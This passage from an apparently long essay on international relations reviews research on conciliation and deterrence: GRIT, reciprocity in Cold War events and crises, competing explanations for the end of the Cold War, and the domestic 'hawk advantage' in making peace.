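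Leniency did badly in Axelrod's second tournament, where every defection was deliberate, but well in the laboratory, where some were accidental. A laboratory partner who meant to cooperate would appear to defect one time in eight, but twice in a row only one time in 64, so it made sense to wait for a second defection before retaliating.

### Osgood's GRIT

Tit-for-tat offers no way out of a long hostile rivalry, because each side waits for the other to change first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a remedy he called GRIT, short for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. Osgood was one of the critics who had seen a self-fulfilling prophecy in American policy. In GRIT, one side begins alone and proceeds as follows.

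1. It announces publicly that it plans a series of conciliatory steps, and explains that they are meant to reduce tension.
2. It announces each step in advance and carries it out on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. It chooses steps that the rival can verify.
3. It invites the rival to respond, but lets it decide how.
4. It continues for a while even if no response comes.
5. If the rival responds, it takes slightly larger risks in its next steps. If the rival tries to take advantage, it resists just enough to restore the previous position, and then resumes.

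While making conciliatory moves, the state keeps its nuclear deterrent and enough conventional forces to meet an attack, which limits what a greedy rival can gain. Announcing the moves publicly makes it harder for a suspicious rival to explain them away, as Dulles did with the Soviet troop cut of 1956.

In Axelrod's game, a player stuck in mutual defection loses 1 point for each round in which it cooperates alone and gains 2 for each round in which its rival also cooperates. Two rounds of mutual cooperation would therefore more than make up for three unanswered initiatives. The possible loss is much greater if an unanswered step could cause a state to lose a war, which is why Osgood wanted the early steps to be small.

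Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested GRIT on students playing the prisoner's dilemma. The students thought they were playing against another person or group, but the experimenters controlled the other side's moves. The other side typically announced that it wanted to cooperate, said what it would do next, and then did it. Students generally cooperated more with this strategy than with a competitive or random one, and in some experiments more than with tit-for-tat. Even students who had begun competitively tended to respond by cooperating.

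Cooperation without retaliation fared much worse. In a 1965 experiment by Gerald Shure, Robert Meeker and Earle Hansford, students could use force against a partner who refused on principle to use it. Most kept exploiting him even after they learned about his principles. This result gives some experimental support to Osgood's insistence on keeping the means to retaliate and to deterrence theorists' fear of unconditional concessions.

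These experiments have one big advantage over historical evidence. The experimenters decided which strategy each student would face, so differences in the students' characters cannot easily explain the results. But the students knew the payoffs, risked very little, and had no generals or voters to satisfy. Kertzer's finding that elites and ordinary people react similarly to experimental treatments makes the use of students less worrying, but it does not address the low stakes.

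### The Kennedy experiment

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in a 1967 article that President Kennedy had tried something close to GRIT. On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy asked Americans in a speech at American University in Washington to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

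The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming Western broadcasts. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up the "hotline", a direct link between their capitals. In August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and in October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union. The exchange of gestures had slowed by the time Kennedy was assassinated in November.

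Etzioni took this as evidence that small gestures can lower tension enough for serious negotiation to begin. He accepted that the opening moves involved little military sacrifice, since the United States had recently finished a large series of tests and the Soviet bombers were probably being phased out anyway. He did not see this as an objection, because he thought the first steps worked psychologically and could therefore be safe.

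It is an objection if one wants to know what the gestures revealed, because a greedy Soviet Union could have made them as easily as a frightened one. Both governments also had other reasons to improve relations that year. The missile crisis had scared them, they had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the Soviet quarrel with China had become public. A supporter of the deterrence model would add that the thaw followed a Soviet retreat over Cuba, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons. The Soviet missile build-up continued through the rest of the decade.

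The episode shows that a rival can reciprocate an American initiative instead of exploiting it. It is much weaker evidence that the initiative caused the thaw, because nobody knows what would have happened that summer without the speech.

### Decades of small events

Studying thousands of events instead of one summer can reduce the risk of mistaking coincidence for reciprocity. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman did this for the United States, the Soviet Union and China in *Three-Way Street* (1990). They used data sets covering much of the Cold War, in which coders had rated events reported in the press, such as visits, protests and threats, on a scale from cooperative to hostile.

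A government's friendliness this month is usually easy to predict from its friendliness last month, so Goldstein and Freeman tested whether the rival's recent behaviour improved the prediction. It often did. Governments tended to return both cooperation and hostility, although the strength of the effect varied between pairs of countries and data sets. They also tended to continue their existing behaviour, so an isolated gesture was likely to have little effect. Initiatives had to continue for some time to overcome this inertia, as Mikhail Gorbachev's later did.

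The finding that hostility brought hostility fits the spiral model and is hard to reconcile with the idea that toughness generally made these powers behave better. But most of the events were routine diplomacy, and a government that returns a friendly visit might still exploit a major concession, such as the surrender of a mountain range.

Not every rival reciprocates. In 1997 Goldstein and Jon Pevehouse applied similar methods to the war in Bosnia and found that Serb forces tended to treat the Bosnian government better after outside powers had acted against the Serbs. The deterrence model predicts this response from an ambitious side.

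### Bullying, appeasing and reciprocating in crises

Crises provide far fewer cases than routine diplomacy, but a misjudgement during a crisis can lead directly to war. Russell Leng and Hugh Wheeler (1979) compared four strategies across 20 serious twentieth-century disputes.

| Strategy | What the state does |
|---|---|
| Bullying | Makes increasingly severe threats until the rival complies |
| Appeasing | Offers increasingly generous inducements until the rival complies |
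| Trial and error | Repeats what worked last time and changes what did not |
| Reciprocating | Answers in kind, with an occasional conciliatory move of its own |

Bullying was the strategy most closely associated with war, which is consistent with the spiral model, while appeasing tended to end in diplomatic defeat, as the deterrence model would predict. Reciprocating offered the best chance of avoiding both war and defeat, even against a bully. Leng extended the work to 40 crises in *Interstate Crisis Behavior, 1816–1980* (1993) and again found that reciprocating strategies did best.

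In a 1983 study, Leng also followed six pairs of rival states through three crises each. He found that a government that had lost one crisis was usually more coercive in the next, so a victory that humiliates the other side may cause trouble later. The losers seem to have concluded that they had not been tough enough, which is the same inference that keeps a spiral going.

Paul Huth (1988) examined a narrower problem, the defence of an ally or client against a threatened attack. Deterrence succeeded in 34 of the 58 such cases he identified between 1885 and the 1980s. It worked best when the defender could deny the attacker a quick victory. Defenders also did better with "firm-but-flexible" diplomacy, in which they refused to yield to threats but offered a compromise, than when they refused to compromise or made large concessions. Matching the attacker's military preparations worked better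 than exceeding them or falling short.

Deterrence was also more likely to fail if the defender had backed down in its last confrontation with the same attacker, or had won it by bullying. The first result supports the deterrence model's warning about concessions, and the second fits Leng's finding about resentful losers. Lebow and Stein disputed the data behind this line of research, arguing that in many of the cases nobody had been planning an attack, so deterrence could not have succeeded or failed.

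A deeper difficulty is that governments do not choose their strategies at random. Imagine 100 crises, half with fearful rivals and half with greedy ones, in which the defender's strategy has no effect on the outcome. Fearful rivals settle peacefully 80 percent of the time and greedy ones 20 percent. If defenders can usually tell which kind they face, they might reciprocate with 40 of the fearful rivals and 10 of the greedy ones, and bully the rest. Reciprocators would then settle 34 of their 50 crises and bullies 16 of their 50. Reciprocating would appear to work more than twice as often as bullying, even though the choice between them made no difference.

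Classifying strategies can create a similar illusion. A state playing tit-for-tat against a rival that is always hostile will be hostile almost every time too, and a researcher who sees only its actions could easily call it a bully. The same state would look flexible if its rival made a concession and it responded in kind. So some of the link between reciprocating and peace may reflect the kind of rival rather than the strategy.

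The crisis studies still have some value. Lindskold's experiments, which avoid the problem by assigning strategies, support the same conclusion. But Leng and Huth probably overstate the size of the advantage.

### Who can afford restraint

Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues provide a newer test in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (2024), written for a project supporting US Strategic Command. They analysed 300 crises between 1963 and 2019 and divided the opening of each into the triggering act, the defender's response and the challenger's reply. They recorded only whether each of these moves involved violence.

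Defenders were more likely to answer a non-violent challenge without violence when the challenger spent heavily on its military or had many allies. Beardsley and colleagues think that restraint by a visibly strong state does not look like weakness. In their example, an American envoy visiting Pyongyang in October 2002 accused North Korea of acquiring technology for making nuclear weapons, and North Korea admitted it. The pattern fits Kupchan's finding that the stronger side usually makes the first concession. But strength does not guarantee a peaceful response. When Russia moved troops into South Ossetia in August 2008, Georgia mobilised and declared war.

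The pattern was also absent at the next stage. Challengers were no more likely to return restraint from a strong defender than from a weak one. They were more likely to return it when they had a good human rights record, or an ally with many other commitments and therefore a strong interest in avoiding war.

The researchers were surprised to find that states were more likely to answer violence with violence when the stakes were low, perhaps because neither side expected a border clash to become a major war. A state that uses limited force in a minor dispute, hoping to shock its rival into backing down, may therefore face limited force in return.

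Only 5 of the study's 18 predictions held up, and with so many tests, some of those may have held up by chance. The measure is also crude, because a threat, a blockade and a generous offer all count as non-violent. The results are therefore better evidence about whether restraint in the use of force is mutual than about whether rivals return concessions.

The Iraq crisis of 2002–03 illustrates the difference. In September 2002 President George W. Bush set out the conditions that Iraq had to meet on its weapons programmes. Iraq made a real concession by letting inspectors back in, but they reported that it was not complying fully. After years of Iraqi obstruction, American leaders saw this partial cooperation as more deceit, and in March 2003 the United States invaded. Iraq turned out to have no nuclear, chemical or biological arsenal.

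## Did strength or reassurance end the Cold War?

Both camps claim the end of the Cold War as a success, and both base the claim on the order of events. Supporters of firmness point out that the United States armed heavily in the early 1980s and that the Soviet Union retreated a few years later. Supporters of reassurance reply that the retreat began only after President Reagan had turned to negotiation and Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded that the West would not attack.

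### From the build-up to 1989

- 1981–85: Reagan sped up an increase in military spending that President Carter had begun. By 1985 the Pentagon's budget was almost twice what it had been in 1980, according to Gaddis, in *John Lewis Gaddis on Reagan and Gorbachev*. After inflation, it had grown by about half.
- March 1983: Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Two weeks later he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down missiles, partly from space.
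- Autumn 1983: A Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet forces went on alert. New American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks.
- 16 January 1984: Reagan gave a televised speech about the two countries' common interests.
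- March 1985: Gorbachev became Soviet leader.
- October 1986: At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. They failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory.
- December 1987: The two signed the INF treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Brookings (2016) puts the number destroyed at 2,692. Of these, 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American.
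- December 1988: Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut 500,000 troops, about 13 percent of a force that a Hoover Institution study puts at 3.9 million. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe.
- 1989: The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, the Berlin Wall opened in November, and Soviet forces did not intervene.

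The Soviet Union lasted until December 1991. Its collapse and the end of the Cold War were separate events, and an explanation of one may not explain the other.

### Four explanations

The historian William Inboden gives the fullest recent version of the view that pressure worked in *The Peacemaker* (2022). In a passage quoted in *A Roundtable on William Inboden, The Peacemaker* (McCormick, Donaghy and colleagues, 2023), he argues that Reagan forced Moscow into "an arms race that they could neither afford nor win", so that it had to negotiate from weakness. He calls the outcome a "negotiated surrender". In a talk recorded in CSIS's *Book Event*, he said Reagan also wanted the pressure to bring a reformer to power, but accepted that Gorbachev's colleagues chose him largely for internal reasons. Inboden thinks Reagan and Gorbachev were both essential, though he would give Reagan more of the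 credit if he had to choose.

Lebow and Stein hold nearly the opposite view, that the American build-up prolonged the Cold War and Gorbachev's persistent search for an accommodation ended it. In *The Great Transition* (1994), Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, located the causes almost entirely inside the Soviet Union. According to Jervis's summary in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), Garthoff gave American actions only a small and mostly harmful part. Thomas Risse-Kappen's *Did "Peace Through Strength" End the Cold War?* (1991) examined the INF treaty and gave much of the credit to Gorbachev's new ideas about security, some of which came from Western European advocates of "common security".

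Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, treat Soviet economic decline as the main reason the Cold War ended. Soviet growth rates fell by half between 1975 and 1980. Defence took 15 to 20 percent of national output, and subsidies to Eastern Europe were rising. Other great powers have declined without giving up so much, but Brooks and Wohlforth think the Soviet Union was unusually vulnerable. Even on a generous estimate, its economy had never exceeded 57 percent of the size of the American one, and with only two superpowers, any Soviet loss benefited the United States. The Soviet Union was also cut off from the international alliances between firms that were speeding up technological progress in the West.

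Kydd's 2005 book argues that Gorbachev's concessions were costly signals that persuaded Western leaders the Soviet Union had become a security-seeking state. This account is compatible with any of the other explanations, because it explains why the West stopped being afraid but not why Gorbachev wanted to reassure it.

The explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Timing | Soviet military spending | Politburo reasoning |
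|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure worked | Soviet policy softens after the build-up | Rises to match the Americans, or falls when leaders give up | We cannot win this race |
| Pressure delayed change | Policy hardens under pressure and softens after reassurance | Stays the same or rises under pressure | The West will not attack, so we can concede |
| Economic decline | Retreat deepens as the economy worsens | Leaders cap it, then cut it | We cannot afford our position |
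| Costly concessions | Western distrust falls after each real sacrifice | Cuts fall on forces suited to attack | They will not trust us unless we give something up |

### What the Soviet Union spent

Spending figures are evidence against the idea that Reagan bankrupted the Soviet Union by forcing it into an arms race. CIA estimates in Frances FitzGerald's history of SDI, which Arms Control Wonk (2004) quotes, show Soviet military spending growing by 1.3 percent a year for the decade after 1975, or about 14 percent in total. The American military budget grew by an average of 8 percent a year during its build-up. Lebow and Stein also wrote in The Atlantic in 1994, in a passage that One Salient Oversight (2012) reproduces, that Soviet spending did not rise or fall in response to American spending.

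Soviet spending later rose modestly, by 4.3 percent a year from 1985 to 1987, as a result of earlier decisions. An essay on History News Network reports that in late 1984 the Kremlin wrote a 45 percent increase into its next five-year plan. If so, the main effect of American pressure on the Soviet budget was to raise it for a while, which fits the view that pressure delayed change. But purchases of offensive strategic weapons, which competed most directly with American forces, grew by only 1.4 percent a year.

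SDI did not set off an arms race either. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* says that scholars who searched the Soviet archives found no panicked response to American rearmament. Soviet scientists advised that cheap countermeasures could defeat a missile shield. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition of the INF treaty. He therefore made his first big arms concession while the programme continued and after it had begun to look less dangerous.

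Even so, Soviet leaders had taken on a huge military burden long before Reagan's election, and it became harder to afford as the economy stalled. A weaker version of Inboden's argument is still tenable, in which Gorbachev made concessions because he feared an arms race that had not yet begun.

### What Soviet leaders said in private

Good evidence supports this weaker form. On 4 October 1986, a week before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that another round of the arms race would be a disaster because the country was "already at the limit of our capabilities". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the historian Sarah Paine quotes him telling the Politburo that the Americans were using SDI "to exhaust us".

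These remarks support the decline explanation at least as well. A richer Soviet Union would have had less to fear from SDI, and a poorer one might have retreated even without the program. Gorbachev was also trying to win his colleagues over to concessions, so he had reason to dwell on the dangers of refusing them. But he seems to have believed what he said about money. After his speech at the United Nations in December 1988, the Politburo considered publishing the true size of the defence burden to quiet criticism at home. He refused because people who saw the figure would think his cuts absurdly small.

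Soviet leaders were worrying about the costs of empire before Reagan's policies had much time to work. *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* (Trachtenberg, 2014) points to a Politburo meeting on 10 December 1981, when the independent trade union Solidarity was threatening Communist rule in Poland. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said that Soviet troops would not go in "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity". He feared Western economic sanctions and said the leadership had to think of its own country first. The Polish government imposed martial law three days later, so nobody found out whether the Politburo would have kept to this position.

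The historian Mark Kramer, who published the record in English, finds Andropov's remark hard to reconcile with the rest of his policy. Kramer also raises the main objection to the decline explanation. Politburo records from 1980 onward show frequent worry about the country's relative power, but Kramer thinks neither Andropov nor his immediate predecessor or successor would have considered Gorbachev's liberalising steps. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that leaders always take time to react to bad news and try familiar remedies first.

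Gorbachev began by raising military spending, escalating the war in Afghanistan and sending more weapons to Soviet clients abroad. The large unilateral cuts came in 1988, after his economic programme had failed and the budget deficit had grown from 2.4 percent of national output to 8.8 percent in two years. This timing is the best evidence for Brooks and Wohlforth's argument that economic decline drove the Soviet retreat. It counts against the view that Gorbachev arrived with a finished plan for peace. It also weakens the claim that pressure alone explains the retreat, since Congress had started trimming the American defence budget after 1985.

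However, his economic programme caused some of the deficit, so the crisis that pushed him to retreat was partly his own doing. Decline also does not always make leaders conciliatory. North Korea lost its Soviet aid in the 1990s and went through a famine without opening up or giving up its weapons programmes.

### Which concessions convinced the West?

Western governments paid little attention to Gorbachev's smaller concessions. In August 1985 he stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed the offer, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. The INF treaty was more persuasive because Moscow gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States and let inspectors onto its bases. In May 1988 Reagan stood in Red Square and said that his "evil empire" phrase belonged to another era.

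The troop cut that December made it harder to launch a surprise attack on Western Europe, because it removed tanks and river-crossing units from the front. Yet in January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, said on television that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western allies. President George H. W. Bush spent months reviewing policy. Most of the remaining doubts faded only after Gorbachev gave up control of Eastern Europe.

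This sequence matches Kydd's theory well, but economic decline makes the signals weaker evidence of Soviet motives. Suppose an observer thinks the Soviet Union is as likely to be greedy as security-seeking. If 80 percent of security-seeking states in its position would cut 500,000 troops, and only 20 percent of greedy ones would, the cut raises the chance that it is security-seeking from 50 to 80 percent. If greedy states are so short of money that 60 percent of them would also make the cut, the chance rises only to 57 percent, so Scowcroft could reasonably wait for more evidence.

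Giving up Eastern Europe also saved the Soviet Union money, but it was harder to dismiss as mere cost-cutting. The region was a buffer against invasion and was where any Soviet attack on the West would have started, so a state that still hoped to dominate Europe would have tried to keep it. Once the Soviet Union had given it up, the West also had less need to judge Soviet intentions, because the Soviets were far less able to attack.

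### Did Reagan change course first?

The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Reagan turned toward reassurance more than a year before Gorbachev took office. She dates the change to a period of about ten weeks, according to the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, which summarises her book *The Reagan Reversal* (1997). On 31 October 1983 a senior State Department official described the Soviet Union as the greatest threat to world security, but on 16 January 1984 Reagan spoke of common interests.

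The war scare came in between. On 18 November, a week after Able Archer ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them, without going soft, that nobody in Washington intended one. This was the central idea of the spiral model. A 1990 report by the president's intelligence advisers concluded that the danger may have been serious. Others doubt this, including the historian Simon Miles, who called it "the war scare that wasn't" in a 2020 article. In the roundtable on Inboden's book, Aaron Donaghy notes that the most important Soviet documents are still secret. Reagan's beliefs matter more here than how close war really was, and the reports of Soviet fear clearly affected him.

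Even so, the ten-week account is too simple. Reagan had already met the Soviet ambassador privately in February 1983, and Fischer has since substantially revised her position. Inboden thinks there was no reversal because Reagan combined pressure and diplomacy from the start. He cites Reagan's friendly handwritten letter to Brezhnev in 1981 and the lifting of an embargo on grain sales. In December 1981, Reagan told the Pope's representative that the United States could threaten to outbuild the Soviets and then invite them to join in arms reductions. *We Win, They Lose*, in the Claremont Review of Books, treats this exchange as proof that he armed in order to negotiate.

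Donaghy replies that farm-state senators had demanded the grain decision and that a harsh formal letter accompanied the friendly one. Reagan's approach to the Soviets in 1981 and 1982 consisted mostly of sanctions, weapons and insults. Donaghy treats 1983 as a year of transition, in which pragmatists led by Secretary of State George Shultz gained influence over the hard-liners. This seems the better account of how American policy looked to the Soviets, whatever Reagan had hoped for all along. A critical review in The New Republic similarly complains that Inboden relies too heavily on American sources. These sources are good evidence of what Reagan wanted but much weaker evidence of why the Soviets conceded.

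The January 1984 speech brought no quick result. The Soviet Union boycotted the Los Angeles Olympics that summer and returned to arms talks only in March 1985, with the American missiles still in place. Supporters of pressure can fairly cite that return as evidence for their view. Miles's *Engaging the Evil Empire* (2020) finds that the two governments had been talking quietly since the start of the decade despite their public hostility, which makes it harder to argue that any single event was the turning point.

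Melvyn Leffler, in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), credits Reagan's goodwill, desire to negotiate and sincere wish to abolish nuclear weapons rather than the build-up. Leffler thinks these reassured Gorbachev enough to keep him on a course whose end he did not foresee. Reagan's reputation as a hawk also helped by protecting him from critics at home. His Soviet policy, at least in his second term, is therefore a poor example of firmness without reassurance.

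### Was it a security dilemma at all?

Reassurance could have ended the Cold War earlier only if fear kept it going. In a 2001 article, Jervis asked whether it did. If the Cold War was a security dilemma, both sides' archives should show leaders who mainly wanted to keep what they had and who held back from a settlement because they feared exploitation.

The United States roughly fitted this description. It had most of what it wanted in 1945 and would gladly have kept the world as it was. Soviet leaders could not accept that, even in principle. When President Kennedy suggested to Nikita Khrushchev in 1961 that they compete without harming each other's vital interests, Khrushchev answered that communism would triumph because history was moving that way, and that trying to stop an idea would make conflict inevitable. Soviet leaders seldom took big risks for this belief, but they welcomed revolutions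 abroad and thought it their duty to help them.

American leaders also went beyond defence. They feared that the loss of one country would lead to the loss of others, so they tried to shrink Soviet influence wherever they could. Jervis calls the result a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides might settle for security but their beliefs and circumstances prevent them from achieving it. He saw few of the opportunities for diplomacy that an ordinary security dilemma offers, especially under Stalin, who needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home.

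Fear did not always have the effect the spiral model predicts. During the Cuban missile crisis, it made both leaders more careful, and each probably settled for less than he could have obtained.

Jervis did find ordinary security dilemmas within the larger conflict. From the mid-1960s, both sides kept building nuclear weapons because they feared falling behind, and neither wanted superiority mainly to bully the other. In Europe, Soviet forces were ready to attack, although the archives have revealed no serious plan for an unprovoked invasion. NATO had to assume the worst, and the United States developed more ways of using nuclear weapons, which threatened the Soviet Union. A defensive Soviet posture, which Gorbachev began to adopt in 1988, could have eased this part of the rivalry years earlier.

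Jervis concluded that good diplomacy could have produced periods of détente but no real end to the Cold War. A real end came only after Gorbachev gave up the idea that world politics was a struggle between classes. If Jervis is right, a more generous American policy toward Brezhnev would have achieved limited agreements at best. He acknowledged that even complete archives might not reveal how Soviet leaders would have answered an offer that nobody made. The Politburo's discussion of Poland is another reason for caution, since by 1981 Soviet leaders may have cared less about spreading communism, and more about the burden of doing so, than their doctrine suggests.

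### The limits of a single case

Pressure came first, American reassurance second and the large Soviet concessions third. This order is consistent with three explanations. The pressure may have worked after a delay, the reassurance may have worked despite the pressure, or the reassurance may have worked only because pressure had come first, as Inboden's two-track strategy implies.

The INF treaty offers some support for the combination of strength and reassurance. In 1981 Reagan proposed that neither side have intermediate-range missiles, and Moscow refused. Gorbachev later compared the American missiles that arrived from 1983 to a pistol held to his country's head, and without them he would have had much less reason to scrap his own. But they had also helped drive the Soviets out of the talks, and Gorbachev's predecessors had not agreed to eliminate both sides' missiles.

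The best comparison would be a period when Washington tried conciliation without a military build-up. Détente in the 1970s comes closest, and it ended in mutual recrimination over Africa and Afghanistan. But Brezhnev led the Soviet Union then, and high oil prices were helping its economy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of American policy.

The case is also better evidence about Soviet reassurance than about American reassurance, because the weaker side made most of the concessions. Kupchan found that the stronger side usually makes the first concession. Here the United States gave up 846 missiles but kept SDI and its alliances, while the Soviet Union gave up its position in Europe. Nuclear weapons made that retreat less dangerous, since nobody could safely invade a country that still had thousands of them.

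From Moscow, the outcome can seem to confirm the deterrence model. Gorbachev hoped that both alliances would dissolve, but a united Germany joined NATO and only the Warsaw Pact dissolved. According to Jervis, revisionist historians argue that Washington answered each concession by demanding another. The collapse of the Soviet state had other causes, and Vladislav Zubok's *Collapse* (2021) puts Gorbachev's own economic and political reforms at the centre. But better relations with Washington did little for Gorbachev at home. The New York Review of Books observed that he had to find new ways to explain the food queues once he could no longer say that the country was on a war footing.

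## The domestic price of conciliation and the advantage of hawks

A leader may be sure that a rival is frightened and know which concession would calm it, but still withhold that concession because of the reaction at home. In 2004 the political scientist Michael Colaresi found that leaders who cooperated with a rival and got nothing in return were more likely to lose office. Some leaders seem to take this risk into account. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, cites research suggesting that when dovish leaders are comfortably ahead in the polls, they seek better relations with rivals.

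Leaders known for toughness may have more freedom to conciliate. Political scientists call this the hawk advantage. The usual shorthand is "only Nixon could go to China", after the anti-communist president who visited Beijing in 1972.

### Why voters trust a hawk who makes peace

The economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi published the standard explanation in 1998. Leaders have intelligence reports and expert advisers, so they know more than voters about whether a rival can be trusted. Voters can't judge the policy directly, but they know the leader's leanings. A dove likes conciliation in most circumstances, so a dove's proposal is weak evidence that this is a good moment for it. A hawk would propose it only if the case were very good, so voters infer from a hawk's proposal that the case is good.

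Suppose conciliation is the right policy on 40 of every 100 occasions, and only the leader can tell which. A dove proposes it on 36 of those 40 occasions, and also on 36 of the 60 when it is a mistake. A hawk proposes it on 12 of the 40 and 3 of the 60. Conciliation is then right 50 percent of the time when a dove proposes it (36 out of 72) and 80 percent of the time when a hawk does (12 out of 15). Voters who want to be 60 percent sure that conciliation is right will support the hawk and reject the dove, even if both propose the same policy.

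Elections give hawks another reason to conciliate. Kenneth Schultz pointed out in a 2005 article that a leader from a hawkish party who tries diplomacy moves toward the political centre, which may win over undecided voters. A dove who tries diplomacy confirms a reputation for softness, so doves may act tough instead.

A hawk's peace may also last longer than a dove's, because the dovish opposition would have wanted it anyway, whereas a later hawk may reject a dove's agreement. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace*, give the example of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. President Obama avoided a ratification vote that he would probably have lost, so the deal never had support from both parties, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. But later hawks can also abandon a hawk's agreement. George W. Bush, a Republican like Nixon,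 withdrew from Nixon's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after thirty years.

### An experiment with a fictional president

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) tested the theory with a series of survey experiments. Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe one from April and May 2017, in which a representative sample of 1,200 Americans read about an imaginary president in 2027, when relations with China were very tense and the two countries were competing in the Arctic. They randomly varied whether the president had a reputation as a hawk or a dove, and whether he was a Democrat or a Republican. In half the versions he withdrew troops from the Arctic and cancelled exercises there, and in the rest he changed nothing.

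Withdrawing the troops raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by only 12, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China had taken advantage of the gesture, they punished both presidents, but the dove more. If China had responded with friendship, the hawk's approval rose, while the dove still did worse than if he had done nothing.

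Answers to follow-up questions supported both Cukierman and Tommasi's explanation and Schultz's. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they thought a hawk who chose it was more moderate.

The hawk in this experiment still lost support by making the gesture, and gained support only if the rival reciprocated. A hawk who cares mainly about popularity therefore has little reason to try unless the rival is very likely to reciprocate. Respondents also judged the president without hearing from his opponents, who in real life would have quickly criticized the gesture in public.

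### What doves pay

Doves sometimes get their agreements approved, but *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) argues that they have to offer more in return than hawks do. The study covers arms control treaties, which need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

Their model describes each politician by a number *g*, which measures how much the politician values international influence compared with everything else the money could buy. If the politician's country spends a share *m* of its resources on arms and the rival spends *n*, the politician's payoff is

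(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *n*)

The first part is what remains for civilian use, and the second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for. Suppose the country spends 6 percent and the rival 4 percent, and a treaty would cut these to 5 and 2 percent. The rival might cheat and stay at 4.

| Politician | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
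| Dovish president (*g* = 0.16) | 1.036 | 1.064 | 1.039 |
| Typical senator (*g* = 0.25) | 1.090 | 1.129 | 1.089 |
| Hawkish president (*g* = 0.36) | 1.156 | 1.207 | 1.150 |

The hawk, the dove and the senator all want the treaty if the rival will comply. But the dove wants it even if the rival will cheat, because he wanted to spend less on arms anyway. The senator, who doesn't know what the rival will do, can therefore rely on the hawk's signature as a sign that the rival will comply, but not on the dove's.

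A dovish president can overcome this problem by winning the endorsement of a senator who specialises in defence and has seen the same intelligence. Such senators tend to be hawkish and can ask for concessions in return, usually more spending on weapons that the treaty does not cover. Other senators can learn from the endorsement even when they know the president made concessions to get it, because the specialist would have demanded more to endorse a treaty that the rival was going to break.

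Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Treaty | President | Main price at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | Submarines and bombers his aides wanted anyway | Passed the Senate 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | A larger rise in defence spending | Withdrawn |
| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush | Almost nothing | No votes against |
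| New START, 2010 | Obama | $85 billion for modernising nuclear weapons | Passed 71–26 |

President Carter's best hope of an endorsement for the SALT II treaty was Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia whom conservatives respected on defence. Nunn wanted military spending to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3. Carter resisted for months, then announced about 4 percent on 12 December 1979. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he gave up on the treaty. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a book about the episode, thinks the Senate would have ratified it if it had voted that August. If so, Carter's reputation hurt him mainly by causing a delay, during which Soviet actions strengthened the case against the treaty.

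Obama had expected an easy vote, since New START resembled the treaty that Bush had steered through the Senate without opposition. He promised $80 billion for nuclear modernisation when he submitted the treaty, and more after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 elections. Jon Kyl, the Republican whose support he most needed, opposed the treaty anyway. Bob Corker, another Republican senator, and several former Republican secretaries of state supported it.

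These comparisons can't show how much of the premium came from the presidents' dovishness. Russia had invaded Georgia between the two later treaties, and by 2010 Republicans had strong partisan reasons to deny Obama a success. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that partisanship and hawkishness produce the same behaviour in their model. The New START vote also had little to do with ordinary voters, since 83 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

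The premium matters for reassurance because if a president must promise new weapons to win ratification of a treaty that removes others, a frightened rival may be no calmer than before. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama promised. But an arms treaty whose ratification requires $85 billion of nuclear modernisation is weak evidence that a country has become less threatening.

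### Nixon and Carter in China

Richard Nixon had made his name as an opponent of communism. In July 1971 he surprised the country by announcing that he would visit China, which the United States had refused to recognise since the revolution of 1949. In February 1972 he met Mao Zedong in Beijing. In the communiqué at the end of the trip, the United States acknowledged, and did not challenge, the view held by Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it.

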